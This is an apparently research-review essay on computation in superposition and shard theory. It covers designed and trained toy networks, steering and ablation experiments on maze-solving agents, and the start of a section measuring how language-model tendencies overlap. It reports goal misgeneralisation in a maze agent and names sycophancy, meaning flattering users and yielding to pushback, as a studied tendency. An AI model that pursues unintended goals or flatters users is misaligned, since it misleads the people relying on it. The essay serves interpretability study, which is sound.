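Each active circuit leaks a little signal into the circuits that share its neurons. The typical leakage into an inactive circuit is about √(zd/D) of the signal. In the 1,000-neuron network, this is 0.06 when one circuit is active and 0.11 when three are. An inactive circuit may happen to share neurons with all three active ones and receive half the signal when it should receive none.

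Inactive circuits can usually filter out this leakage. Every neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero, so a suitable negative offset keeps the neuron at zero unless its input is large enough. The construction works only for circuits that tolerate a small amount of noise in this way.

Active circuits are harder to protect. Leakage in an inactive circuit passes through that circuit's weights, and some of the result lands on neurons that an active circuit is using. Those neurons are already on, so they pass the noise along with the signal. Every circuit in the network can therefore add noise, even when inactive, because its weights are still there. From the second layer onwards, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is on the order of √((l − 1)zTd²/D²). With one of the 557 circuits active, this is about 0.09 at the second layer and 0.19 at the fifth.

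The 2024 version correctly estimated the noise for a single layer but miscalculated how errors pass from layer to layer. Under its design, they would have grown too fast. If nothing suppresses the noise, each layer multiplies it by about √(Td/D), which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network. For the 557 circuits, the factor is about 1.5. In the corrected version, each circuit uses only a few neurons, so most neurons aren't part of any active circuit and stay at zero, which blocks the noise. The error in an active circuit then grows with the square root of depth.

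The designers tested the corrected version on circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional arrow by a fixed angle at every layer if an on-off signal is on. They first had to adjust the construction, because it assumed that different circuits had uncorrelated weights, and these circuits didn't. They counted a circuit as useless once its error was as large as the arrow's length, because always guessing the average would be just as accurate.

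By this standard, the average circuit worked for the first three of five rotations, or the first four when it was the only one active. All 557 circuits worked for the first two rotations when one was active at a time, and for the first rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

Errors in the later layers grew faster than the theory predicted. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let more noise through, which switched on still more neurons. The designers called this a "seizure".

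Similar circuits also interfere more. The designers' error formula for the rotation circuits gives a mean squared error of about 0.008 at the second layer when one circuit is active and about 0.14 when two are. Most of the increase comes from the weights that the circuits have in common. Motives such as hunger, pleasure and approval may be especially prone to this interference. They are likely to be active together, and they may have similar weights because they favour the same action.

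Other designs remove or correct the noise. Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) eliminates the error, but only if exactly one circuit is active on each input. Hänni and colleagues' *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) adds layers that only correct errors. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a circuit of on-off signals, even a very deep one, whose width is on the order of d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. This kind of correction depends on knowing which values are allowed. A reading of 0.9 can be corrected to 1 if the only options are 0 and 1, but not if 0.9 is a possible strength. A network could therefore preserve whether a motive is active more easily than its exact strength.

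Sharing also makes errors happen together. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, studied a layer that reads the "and" of every pair of m features (such as "hungry and friends present") from one vector, when only k features are active. When k is small enough relative to m and the layer uses the best thresholds, the vector needs about 2k log m dimensions to make it almost certain that every answer is right. Bringing the average number of wrong answers to zero takes about 4k log m.

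The second standard is stricter because all the pairs that involve hunger use the same reading of hunger. If that reading is badly off, many answers are wrong at once. This can happen so rarely that the layer is almost always perfect, yet still raise the average number of errors. A network's circuits can therefore have a low average error rate and still occasionally fail many at a time.

### The limit is set by parameters

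The error in an active circuit stays small only if zTd²/D² is well below 1. Keeping the worst errors small too limits the number of circuits to the order of (D/d)²/z², ignoring logarithmic factors. Apart from the dependence on z, this limit comes from the number of parameters. Each circuit has d² weights between consecutive layers and the large network has D², so (D/d)² circuits would have as many weights in total as the network.

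A simple argument from information theory suggests that no design could do much better. Specifying what each independent circuit does takes a certain amount of information, and the network can store that information only in its parameters. Adler and Shavit reached a similar conclusion about logical operations in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of neurons needed grows with the square root of the number of operations, while the number of parameters needed grows in proportion to it. A network that only represents features needs far fewer neurons, because the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

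So a circuit can use up capacity without having any neurons of its own. Adding a circuit to the shared network adds noise to all the others without taking neurons away from any particular one. Doubling the number of circuits roughly doubles the squared error in the active ones, at least while the errors are small. If shards worked like this, a network could have many more of them than its neuron count would suggest, but not an unlimited number.

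Giving each circuit its own block of d neurons leaves room for D/d circuits. Sharing neurons could allow far more, on the order of (D/d)², but this is only an order of magnitude, and the practical limit may be much lower. In a comment on the rotation test, one of the designers wrote that the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, which allows 0.004 × (D/d)² circuits. The table compares these numbers for circuits with four neurons per layer.

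| Neurons per layer | Circuits in separate blocks | Shared circuits at the 0.004 limit | (D/d)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 62,500 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 6,250,000 |

Sharing beats separate blocks only when D/d is greater than 250, and the hand-built network had a D/d of exactly 250. Its 557 circuits were more than twice what separate blocks would have allowed, but with that many circuits T(d/D)² was about 0.009, also more than twice the limit. This is consistent with the problems that appeared after a few layers. The same designer remarked that networks small enough to run on a laptop allow little superposition within the limit.

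The figure of 250 comes from one kind of circuit, with six copies of each neuron and no layers for error correction, so it may not apply to others. A shallower circuit has fewer layers in which errors can build up, so it might work alongside more circuits. On the other hand, the comparison favors sharing because it leaves out two advantages of separate blocks, which don't interfere with each other and can all be active at once.

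### What trained toy networks do

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. Its designers can choose each weight directly, but training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error. Training may never reach the designed solution, or it may find an easier one. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks that seem to require shared neurons and examined the results.

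In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the "and" of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 on-off inputs, usually with three inputs on at a time. In the standard setting, the network had 1,000 neurons followed by a layer that read out the answers.

After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, typically 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table uses hunger and the presence of friends as the two inputs, adds an offset of 0.05 to every neuron, and ignores the other inputs.

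| Hungry | Friends present | A: positive for both | B1: positive for hunger only | B2: positive for friends only | C: negative for both | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the "and" of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout averages over many neurons in each class. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four classes, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 answers. This was still true when Newgas gave the network as many neurons as pairs, enough for each pair to have its own. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

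This is the opposite of the 2025 construction, in which each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. The difference may be due to depth. Newgas's network had only one layer of neurons, so it didn't have to stop noise from passing between layers. One of the construction's designers reports preliminary experiments that support this explanation. Toy networks with one layer learned to confine their circuits to a few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate the effect of earlier layers.

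The inputs to Newgas's network were not themselves in superposition, and its readout layer had plenty of parameters. In 2025, Braun and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. The network achieved a lower loss than the obvious solution of computing 50 of them perfectly and ignoring the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition.

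Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The architecture accidentally mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the network gained its advantage by predicting this mixture. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. When they took a network trained with the mixing and trained it further on clean targets, its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.

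The same task does produce shared computation under a different loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the source of the mixing and minimised the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. Doubling an error multiplies its contribution to the loss by four under the square and by sixteen under the fourth power, so ignoring half the inputs is penalised much more heavily. Training with the squared loss still found the obvious solution, but training with the fourth power produced a network that computed all 100 functions about equally well. The obvious solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that network's.

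In the network trained on the fourth power, each input activated a combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 combinations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons used by another. In every case, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input. The set of active neurons therefore identified the input, even though each neuron was shared with other inputs. Sharing also weakened the network's outputs to about 81 per cent of their correct strength on average, which reduced the leakage into the outputs for inactive inputs.

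Whether a network shares neurons can therefore depend on how its training penalises errors, even if the task and the architecture stay the same. It isn't clear which of the two losses is more like reward-based training. If an agent can earn most of its reward from a few motives, it might learn those well and neglect the others, much as the network with the squared loss neglected half its inputs.

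In *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Gibson found a similar code in a network trained on another task. The network received several words from a large vocabulary and had to give each of them equal probability. It learned to assign each word a combination of neurons and to treat a word as present if all of that word's neurons were on. A Bloom filter, a standard method of checking whether an item belongs to a set, works the same way. Occasionally the input words together switched on all the neurons of a word that wasn't there, and the network treated that word as present too. If shards worked like this, a combination of active motives could sometimes switch on another that nothing in the situation had triggered.

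Training can also produce a network that combines shared computation with another method. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network that has to recognise the names of eight famous athletes and reject mismatched first and last names. Its designers first built a solution with six neurons, each of whose activity counts as evidence for four of the athletes. When they trained a six-neuron network, some of its neurons worked this way, but others unexpectedly gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, so that a correct pair added up to zero and any mismatch didn't.

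Two neurons are enough for this second method, however many names there are, as long as no first or last name appears in more than one pair. Both stay at zero for every famous athlete, so their activations don't reveal which athlete the network has recognised. The athletes are still separable in the weights, since changing the score for "Babe" would make the network reject Babe Ruth without affecting the other seven. Training a two-neuron network reliably produced this method only with a favourable starting point or other help.

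Evidence about large networks is thinner. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found signs that large language models correct errors in particular features, which a deep network with shared neurons would probably need to do. But for the trained networks they surveyed, Shi and colleagues found no reported measurement of whether a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. In early attempts to split the weights of the language model GPT-2 Small into independent components, one of the construction's designers rarely found more components than a layer had neurons, far below the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

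One reason may be that large networks need fewer independent circuits than their abilities suggest. The same designers point out that a model can learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris without two separate look-ups, because both lead to the same answer. The model could use one set of neurons for all the prompts that lead to "Paris". If hunger, pleasure and approval shared a walking circuit, it would likewise take up the capacity of one circuit rather than three.

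## Interventions on maze-solving agents

Designed networks show that circuits can share neurons and stay separate. But nobody designs the motives of an agent that learns from reward, so researchers have to find them by changing the agent's activations and watching what it does. Most of this work is on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze.

### A mouse drawn to cheese and to a corner

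In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes. Turner proposed and supervised the project. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which pass learned filters over an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze, and the mouse moves one square or stays put. The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

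During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Reaching it earned a reward and ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 computer-generated mazes and 200 million steps. When the researchers later put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its trainers didn't intend.

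In an earlier post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than just a cheese shard and a corner shard. In one maze, for example, it usually heads for an empty dead end some way below the corner.

The mouse's training history also makes it hard to apply Pope and Turner's definition of a shard, which groups computations by the reinforcement events that produced them. Every reward came from reaching cheese in the top-right block, so the same events strengthened both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking. By this definition, the mouse arguably has one shard with two subshards. One could argue that the early steps of a rewarded run mostly strengthened heading up and right, while the last few mostly strengthened approaching the cheese, but the definition doesn't specify whether to divide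 a reinforcement event this way. Any case for treating cheese-seeking and corner-seeking as separate shards therefore has to rest on how they work in the trained network.

Mini and colleagues first checked whether the mouse's choices depend on context. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the top-right block and the mouse had to choose at a fork between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. They then tried using three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

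The predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, since the mouse reached the cheese in that share of the mazes. Leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the other distances reduced it by less than one percentage point. The mouse is therefore more likely to go for cheese that lies near where it found cheese in training, as one would expect from shard theory.

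The apparent effect of straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is more surprising. The mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps would matter to an agent that simply maximised its reward. Mini and colleagues took this result as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking, although they were less confident about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps.

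A single circuit that weighed all three distances would produce the same statistics, so predictable choices don't show that there are two influences inside the network. The researchers therefore turned to interventions.

### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 whose high values followed its position.

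The researchers tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations in one maze with their activations from another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, a swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and it should mislead the mouse when the cheese is in a different place. In 200 mazes, swaps changed the most likely move at the fork 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in different places and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place.

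The effects look much smaller when averaged over every square of a maze, probably because the mouse has little to decide on most squares. The table gives the average change in the mouse's move probabilities across 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

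The middle column shows that swapping the cheese-tracking channels disturbed the mouse more than swapping other channels did, even with the cheese in the same place. Turner, Mini and colleagues suspected that they had picked unusually influential channels. But these channels may also carry something besides the cheese's location, and other motives could be using that too, which would be a case of shared computation.

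In another experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. One team member estimated offhand that such edits succeed about half the time for the top left of a maze and about 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right.

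Mini and colleagues measured success by the mouse's average probability of taking the correct step on the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, this probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If these probabilities held at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about twice as often with all 11 channels edited.

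Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. Editing the 11 channels therefore changes only part of the mouse's cheese-seeking, which limits what the channel experiments can show.

Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team therefore regarded the circuits that these channels feed as subshards, each of which makes the mouse seek cheese under slightly different conditions.

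### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also made steering vectors that cover the whole layer. To compute the cheese vector for a maze, they ran the network with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse at the starting square, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then subtracted this vector at every step the mouse took.

At the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations of a maze without cheese. The activations are different at every other square, so the subtraction isn't guaranteed to work there. But in 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random changes of a similar size only made the mouse's movements incoherent.

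Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Grietzer suggested that the vector controls whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, but adding it would do little if the network already registers the cheese. In support of this, the vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same spot, and subtracting it often produces the same moves as removing the cheese from the image. In a few mazes the moves differ, so the subtraction must do more than hide the cheese.

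Turner then looked for a vector to control corner-seeking. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when a path leads all the way to the extreme corner. Turner opened such a path in a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the resulting top-right vector attracted the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped short. The vector often worked in other mazes too, but at 20 times its normal strength it made the mouse more likely to go down or left.

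The top-right vector also works in only one direction. Subtracting it had almost no effect, and Turner had no explanation. The reasoning about the cheese vector may apply in reverse. The top-right vector represents the difference an open path to the extreme corner makes. In a maze with no such path, there would be no signal to remove, and the next ReLU could leave the affected neurons at zero whether or not the vector is subtracted. This conjecture wouldn't explain a failure in mazes where the path is open.

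When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner described the effects as roughly additive, which would make it easier to compare the strengths of the two motives. Mini and colleagues made the weaker claim that the vectors sometimes don't interfere destructively. Both vectors act on the same layer of 32,768 activations, so the two influences seem to be causally separable without having separate neurons.

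However, the combination is an easy test to pass. At a fork, the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner, so making the cheese less attractive also makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and both edits push it the same way. A stricter test would strengthen the pull of the corner and check that the mouse still seeks cheese just as reliably when the two don't compete, for example when the cheese is on the way to the corner.

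Subtracting the cheese vector works in more than one network. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese confined to a block of a different size. Turner found that the subtraction worked in every network that ever took a detour to reach cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the network trained on a two-by-two block.

### Motive or belief

A reader of the post by Turner, Mini and colleagues asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it could simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese most obviously changes the mouse's model of the maze, and what the mouse wants can stay the same.

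If shards share a world model, an edit to it would redirect every motive that relies on it. The successful edits to channel 55 therefore show that cheese-seeking depends on the channel, but not that the channel is used only for cheese-seeking.

Grietzer replied that several channels carry the location of the cheese, and that each of these "perceptual gates" seems to start a computation that favours cheese under different conditions. Another member of the team added that motivations must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target that follows the cheese. Channel 55 supplies the target, so changing the channel changes the motivation.

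The reader agreed that motives must be built from simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to predict what it will do when one of its beliefs changes. Some other part of the agent might allow more reliable control, and the reader would reserve the word "values" for that part. The team accepted this and said they were mainly interested in how learned motives are built.

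Grietzer's reply is more useful for the question of sharing because it can be checked. If the channels were copies of one belief that the rest of the network used in the same way, editing any of them should have the same effect, but editing channel 55 has a different effect from editing channel 42. A network could also keep several versions of a belief for different purposes, though, so this difference doesn't settle whether any of the channels belongs to a motive.

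The top-right vector is open to the same objection. The two mazes used to compute it differ only in their walls, so adding the vector may signal that the way to the corner is open. Mini and colleagues preferred the hypothesis that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. However, Turner found that a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger one, as expected if the vector marks a place.

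The mouse is a poor subject for resolving this dispute because it has only ever sought cheese. A belief about the cheese should affect every motive that concerns the cheese, including a motive to avoid it. Researchers could separate belief from motive in an agent that sometimes seeks an object and sometimes avoids it, since an edit to the belief should redirect both seeking and avoidance.

### Whether corner-seeking uses the same channels

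Mini and colleagues did not test whether the 11 cheese-tracking channels also contribute to corner-seeking. They could have silenced the channels in mazes without cheese and measured how often the mouse still reached the corner. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence, some for shared use and some against it.

Grietzer set only one of the 11 channels, channel 55, to zero in dozens of mazes. Judging by eye, he saw cheese-seeking weaken slightly and no other change. The mouse was also hard to steer away from its route to the corner, which suggests that it was still drawn to the corner while the apparent location of the cheese moved. Turner, Mini and colleagues pointed out that if the network had used the cheese to work out where the top right was, contradictory signals in the channels could have seriously damaged the mouse's ability to find its way.

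However, 11 per cent of decisions changed even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The swaps must have altered something other than the cheese's location, possibly information that the mouse uses to reach the corner.

The evidence of sharing is clearer later in the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the network combines its information to choose a move. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to them. In training-like mazes, a high total in this channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up.

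The table shows what happened at forks where the channel's total was high, in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in its training area and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere.

| At the fork | Cheese in its training area | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse went up, towards the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Mouse went up, towards the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Mouse did not go up, though the cheese was that way | 0% | 4.4% |
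| Mouse did not go up, though the corner was that way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When the cheese was outside its training area, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time, but this usually took it to the corner. Channel 73 showed almost the same pattern for moves to the right. These channels seem to be shared circuitry for action, like the circuit that moves the donut-eater across the room whatever her motive. Other factors also influence the move. With the cheese outside its training area, the mouse went up 99 per cent of the time when the corner lay that way, but only 89 per cent of the time when the cheese did.

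The author then put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, up from 40 per cent. The mouse seldom reaches cheese at the bottom right by going up, so removing a push upwards would help it whatever its motives were. These figures alone therefore don't show that the channel belonged to corner-seeking, or that removing it left cheese-seeking free to operate. If the cheese had been at the top left, the same ablation would probably have made it harder to find. An ablation can make two motives look separate when it has only removed an action that suits one of them better in the mazes tested.

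All this assumes that the mouse seeks the corner. It might simply have a habit of going up and right, or it might go to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested both ideas on a network trained for the same kind of maze. In one maze, where the mouse could go up or take a left turn that led towards the corner, it went left with a probability of 96 per cent. They also put the mouse in the corner, with the cheese to the left. If the corner were a step towards the cheese, the mouse should then have gone left, but the probability that it would was less than 10 per cent. Each test used one maze, so neither result is strong, but they fit an attraction to the corner that is more than a habit of movement and doesn't serve cheese-seeking.

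### When cheese affects the mouse's choice

Contextual activation is part of the definition of a shard, and researchers later tested for it directly in the network that Mini and colleagues studied. They removed all the walls so the mouse could move freely, and compared its preferred moves with and without cheese.

In an empty maze without cheese, the mouse was clearly drawn to the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, it had no obvious preference. Adding cheese sharply changed the mouse's moves near it but had little effect farther away. The attraction to the corner therefore also depends on context, which is another reason to doubt that "go to the top-right corner" fully describes it.

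The researchers expected the later layers to stop encoding cheese that was too far away to influence the mouse. To check, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a layer's activations. The probes detected cheese anywhere in the maze, almost perfectly in most layers and with 90 per cent accuracy even in the output that determines the mouse's move. At the layer where Mini and colleagues had found the 11 channels, a single activation was enough to detect whether the maze contained cheese.

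Yet the size of the cheese's effect on the activations did depend on distance. In the early layers, adding cheese made about the same small difference wherever the mouse was. In the later layers, the difference was large when the mouse was next to the cheese and faded once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The fully connected layer just after the convolutional layers, in which every neuron can draw on the whole maze, responded most strongly.

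This suggests a partial answer to the objection about beliefs. The network registers distant cheese without acting on it, so the belief can be present while the motive is inactive. The strong response in the later layers could indicate that the motive has become active. If so, researchers could use it to check whether cheese-seeking contributed to a particular move, as the Clouseau example requires.

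The response could have causes other than a motive. The layer that showed it most strongly also feeds the part of the network that predicts future reward, and reward is more likely when the cheese is one step away. The mouse also moves differently near cheese, and that alone would change a layer close to the output. The experiment shows where in the network nearby cheese makes a difference, but showing that the difference is a motive would require an intervention on these later layers.

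### An agent that collects keys

Researchers at the University of Cape Town studied an agent that, unlike the mouse, has several objects to look for. It plays a maze game called Heist, in which it must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green and red, and use them to open the locks between it and a gem. The agent mastered the game with a network that has only five convolutional layers.

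The researchers first removed the locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem. In a maze with four arms and a different object in each, it still fetched the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

To find out how the network represents its target, researchers recorded the agent as it walked through a T-shaped maze. At every step they showed the network four versions of the picture, each with a different object at the end of the path. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels, and the researchers found no channels that responded to only one object. As the agent walked, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one of the later convolutional layers and 0.931 in another.

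These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The maze and the agent's position were the same in all four versions, so anything else that affects a channel would also make its averages move together. The steady gap between the levels is more informative, because it suggested that the strength of a channel's activation might determine what the agent pursued.

The researchers tested this by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. An offset of +4.8 in a late convolutional layer made the agent collect the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and an offset of −5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time. With either offset, the agent could still find its way through the maze. Offsets in the late layer sent the agent to the gem at most 3 per cent of the time, but offsets in the earliest layer did so up to 50 per cent of the time.

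The researchers suggest that strongly negative activations mark the places where the agent still has to go. When it collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the beginning of a game to −0.8 at the end. A positive offset therefore makes the start of the game look like a later stage, when the agent has already collected the blue key. This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key. Changing the offset also doesn't select the keys in order, since in an earlier layer a small positive offset of +0.30 led to the red key 75 per cent of the time.

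The researchers clamped the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent always went to the fourth. When they moved the objects around, it avoided the clamped arms whatever was in them. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Clamping provides better evidence than a large offset because zero is a normal value for these activations, so it is less likely to push the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. But the effect depended on the place and not the object, so these channels seem to form a shared map of where to go.

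### Sharing by strength

Like the donut network's neurons, channels that respond to several objects could still carry a separate direction for each one. To check, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many dictionary entries as the layer had channels. The agent performed as well with the reconstructed activations as with the originals. The entries behaved much like the channels, and setting a single entry to different strengths could send the agent to different objects. The researchers concluded that the network uses shared channels and distinguishes the objects by activation strength.

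The network still distinguishes the objects. Its earliest layer has channels that specialise in particular objects, including five that identify the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In the later convolutional layers, a linear probe identified the current target object more than 96 per cent of the time. The probe could achieve this without a separate direction for each object, because it can also tell four objects apart if they occupy well-spaced levels on a single scale.

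This form of sharing is more restrictive than the overlapping arrows in the donut network, because a single activation can't be at the level for the blue key and the level for the green key at once. The key collector avoids this conflict because the keys are in different places, and each place has its own activations. Location could not separate two motives for approaching the same object, such as hunger and a wish for approval.

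The researchers caution that most of the successful edits to individual channels and dictionary entries used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so these edits may show what the weights can do more than what the network usually does. They also caution that the uniform offset, though reliable, may not work through the mechanism that normally selects a target, and that they studied only one small network in one game, mostly at a single point in its training.

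### One shard with a moving target

The two agents seem to use opposite strategies. The mouse has channels that track cheese, while the key collector uses the same channels for everything it collects.

| | Mouse | Key collector |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to find | Cheese | Up to three keys and a gem |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Training mazes | 100,000 | Unlimited |
| What marks a target | High values at the cheese | Strongly negative values at places still to visit |
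| Edit that redirects the agent | One activation set high | A whole layer shifted, or some regions set to zero |

The Cape Town researchers suggested that networks may represent goals differently when they have several. That may be right, but this comparison can't establish it. The mouse's channels could not have been shared among objects, because cheese was the only object it had to find. The networks also differ greatly in size, and a small one may reuse channels because it has fewer. Training the same network on both games would help separate these explanations.

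The keys also probably don't correspond to rival motives. They mattered in training only as steps towards the gem, so the same successes strengthened the pursuit of each. Because the order was fixed, the agent never had to weigh one key against another. It could have a single tendency to go to the next item in the sequence, in which case we would expect shared channels.

However, when there were no locks, the agent still fetched the blue key even though it was useless, so it wasn't working backwards from what it needed to reach the gem. Similarly, the mouse remained drawn to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Pope and Turner's theory allows for this, because a shard can contain subshards that favour different outcomes. But a single shard whose target changes seems the better description, since nothing in training made the keys compete. The study is therefore good evidence that pursuits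 can share channels and still be redirected, but weak evidence about competing motives.

### Other agents with several goals

More recent work on other agents has mostly found a division between choosing a goal and carrying it out. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Many of its channels mark the squares from which the agent will move in a particular direction. Others combine plans for several directions, and a third group responds to objects such as the target squares. A channel for moves to the left can presumably serve a plan for any box. The direction channels resemble the "go up" and "go right" channels in the mouse's network, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* notes that the Sokoban environment makes it infeasible to give such an agent a new target.

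*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined much larger networks that control robots. In one of them, the activations that best distinguished the robot's goals hardly overlapped with those that most affected its movements. This again separates goals from movements, but doesn't show how much two goals overlap with each other. Injecting all 1,024 activations of a layer from one task into another reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to zero in four of the five pairs of tasks, so intervening on a whole layer evidently disrupts more than the choice of goal.

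*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the search for goals inside networks. Up to 1,000 simple networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and a classifier was then trained to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that a goal can be realised in too many ways to leave a recognisable trace. This is a good reason not to expect a cheese shard to look the same in every network. It has less force against the maze experiments, which changed the activations of a particular network and measured what it did next, because networks that store the same goal in different ways can still each respond predictably to the right edit.

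None of these agents had two motives with separate reward histories. A direct test would need an agent that earned rewards for two objects in separate episodes and then had to choose between them. Researchers could weaken its pursuit of one object and measure its pursuit of the other in mazes containing only the second object, so that competition between the two could not explain any change.

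## Measured overlap between behavioural tendencies in language models

Language models have many more tendencies to compare than a maze-solving agent does. A model may flatter its users, give in when they push back, refuse harmful requests, or prioritise one value over another. These tendencies look like motivations and have separate names, but they may still use the same parts of the network. Researchers have used three measures to find out how much they overlap.

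### Three measures of sharing

A language model keeps a long list of activations, called the residual stream, for each word it reads. The attention heads and neurons in every layer read this list and add to it. Researchers usually find a behaviour's direction by averaging the residual stream over examples with the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples without it.

One way to measure overlap is to rank the heads or neurons by their importance to each behaviour and count how many are near the top of both rankings. If the rankings are unrelated, the top K of N components in each will have about K²/N in common by chance. A high count shows that the two behaviours involve the same components, but not that those components do the same job for both.

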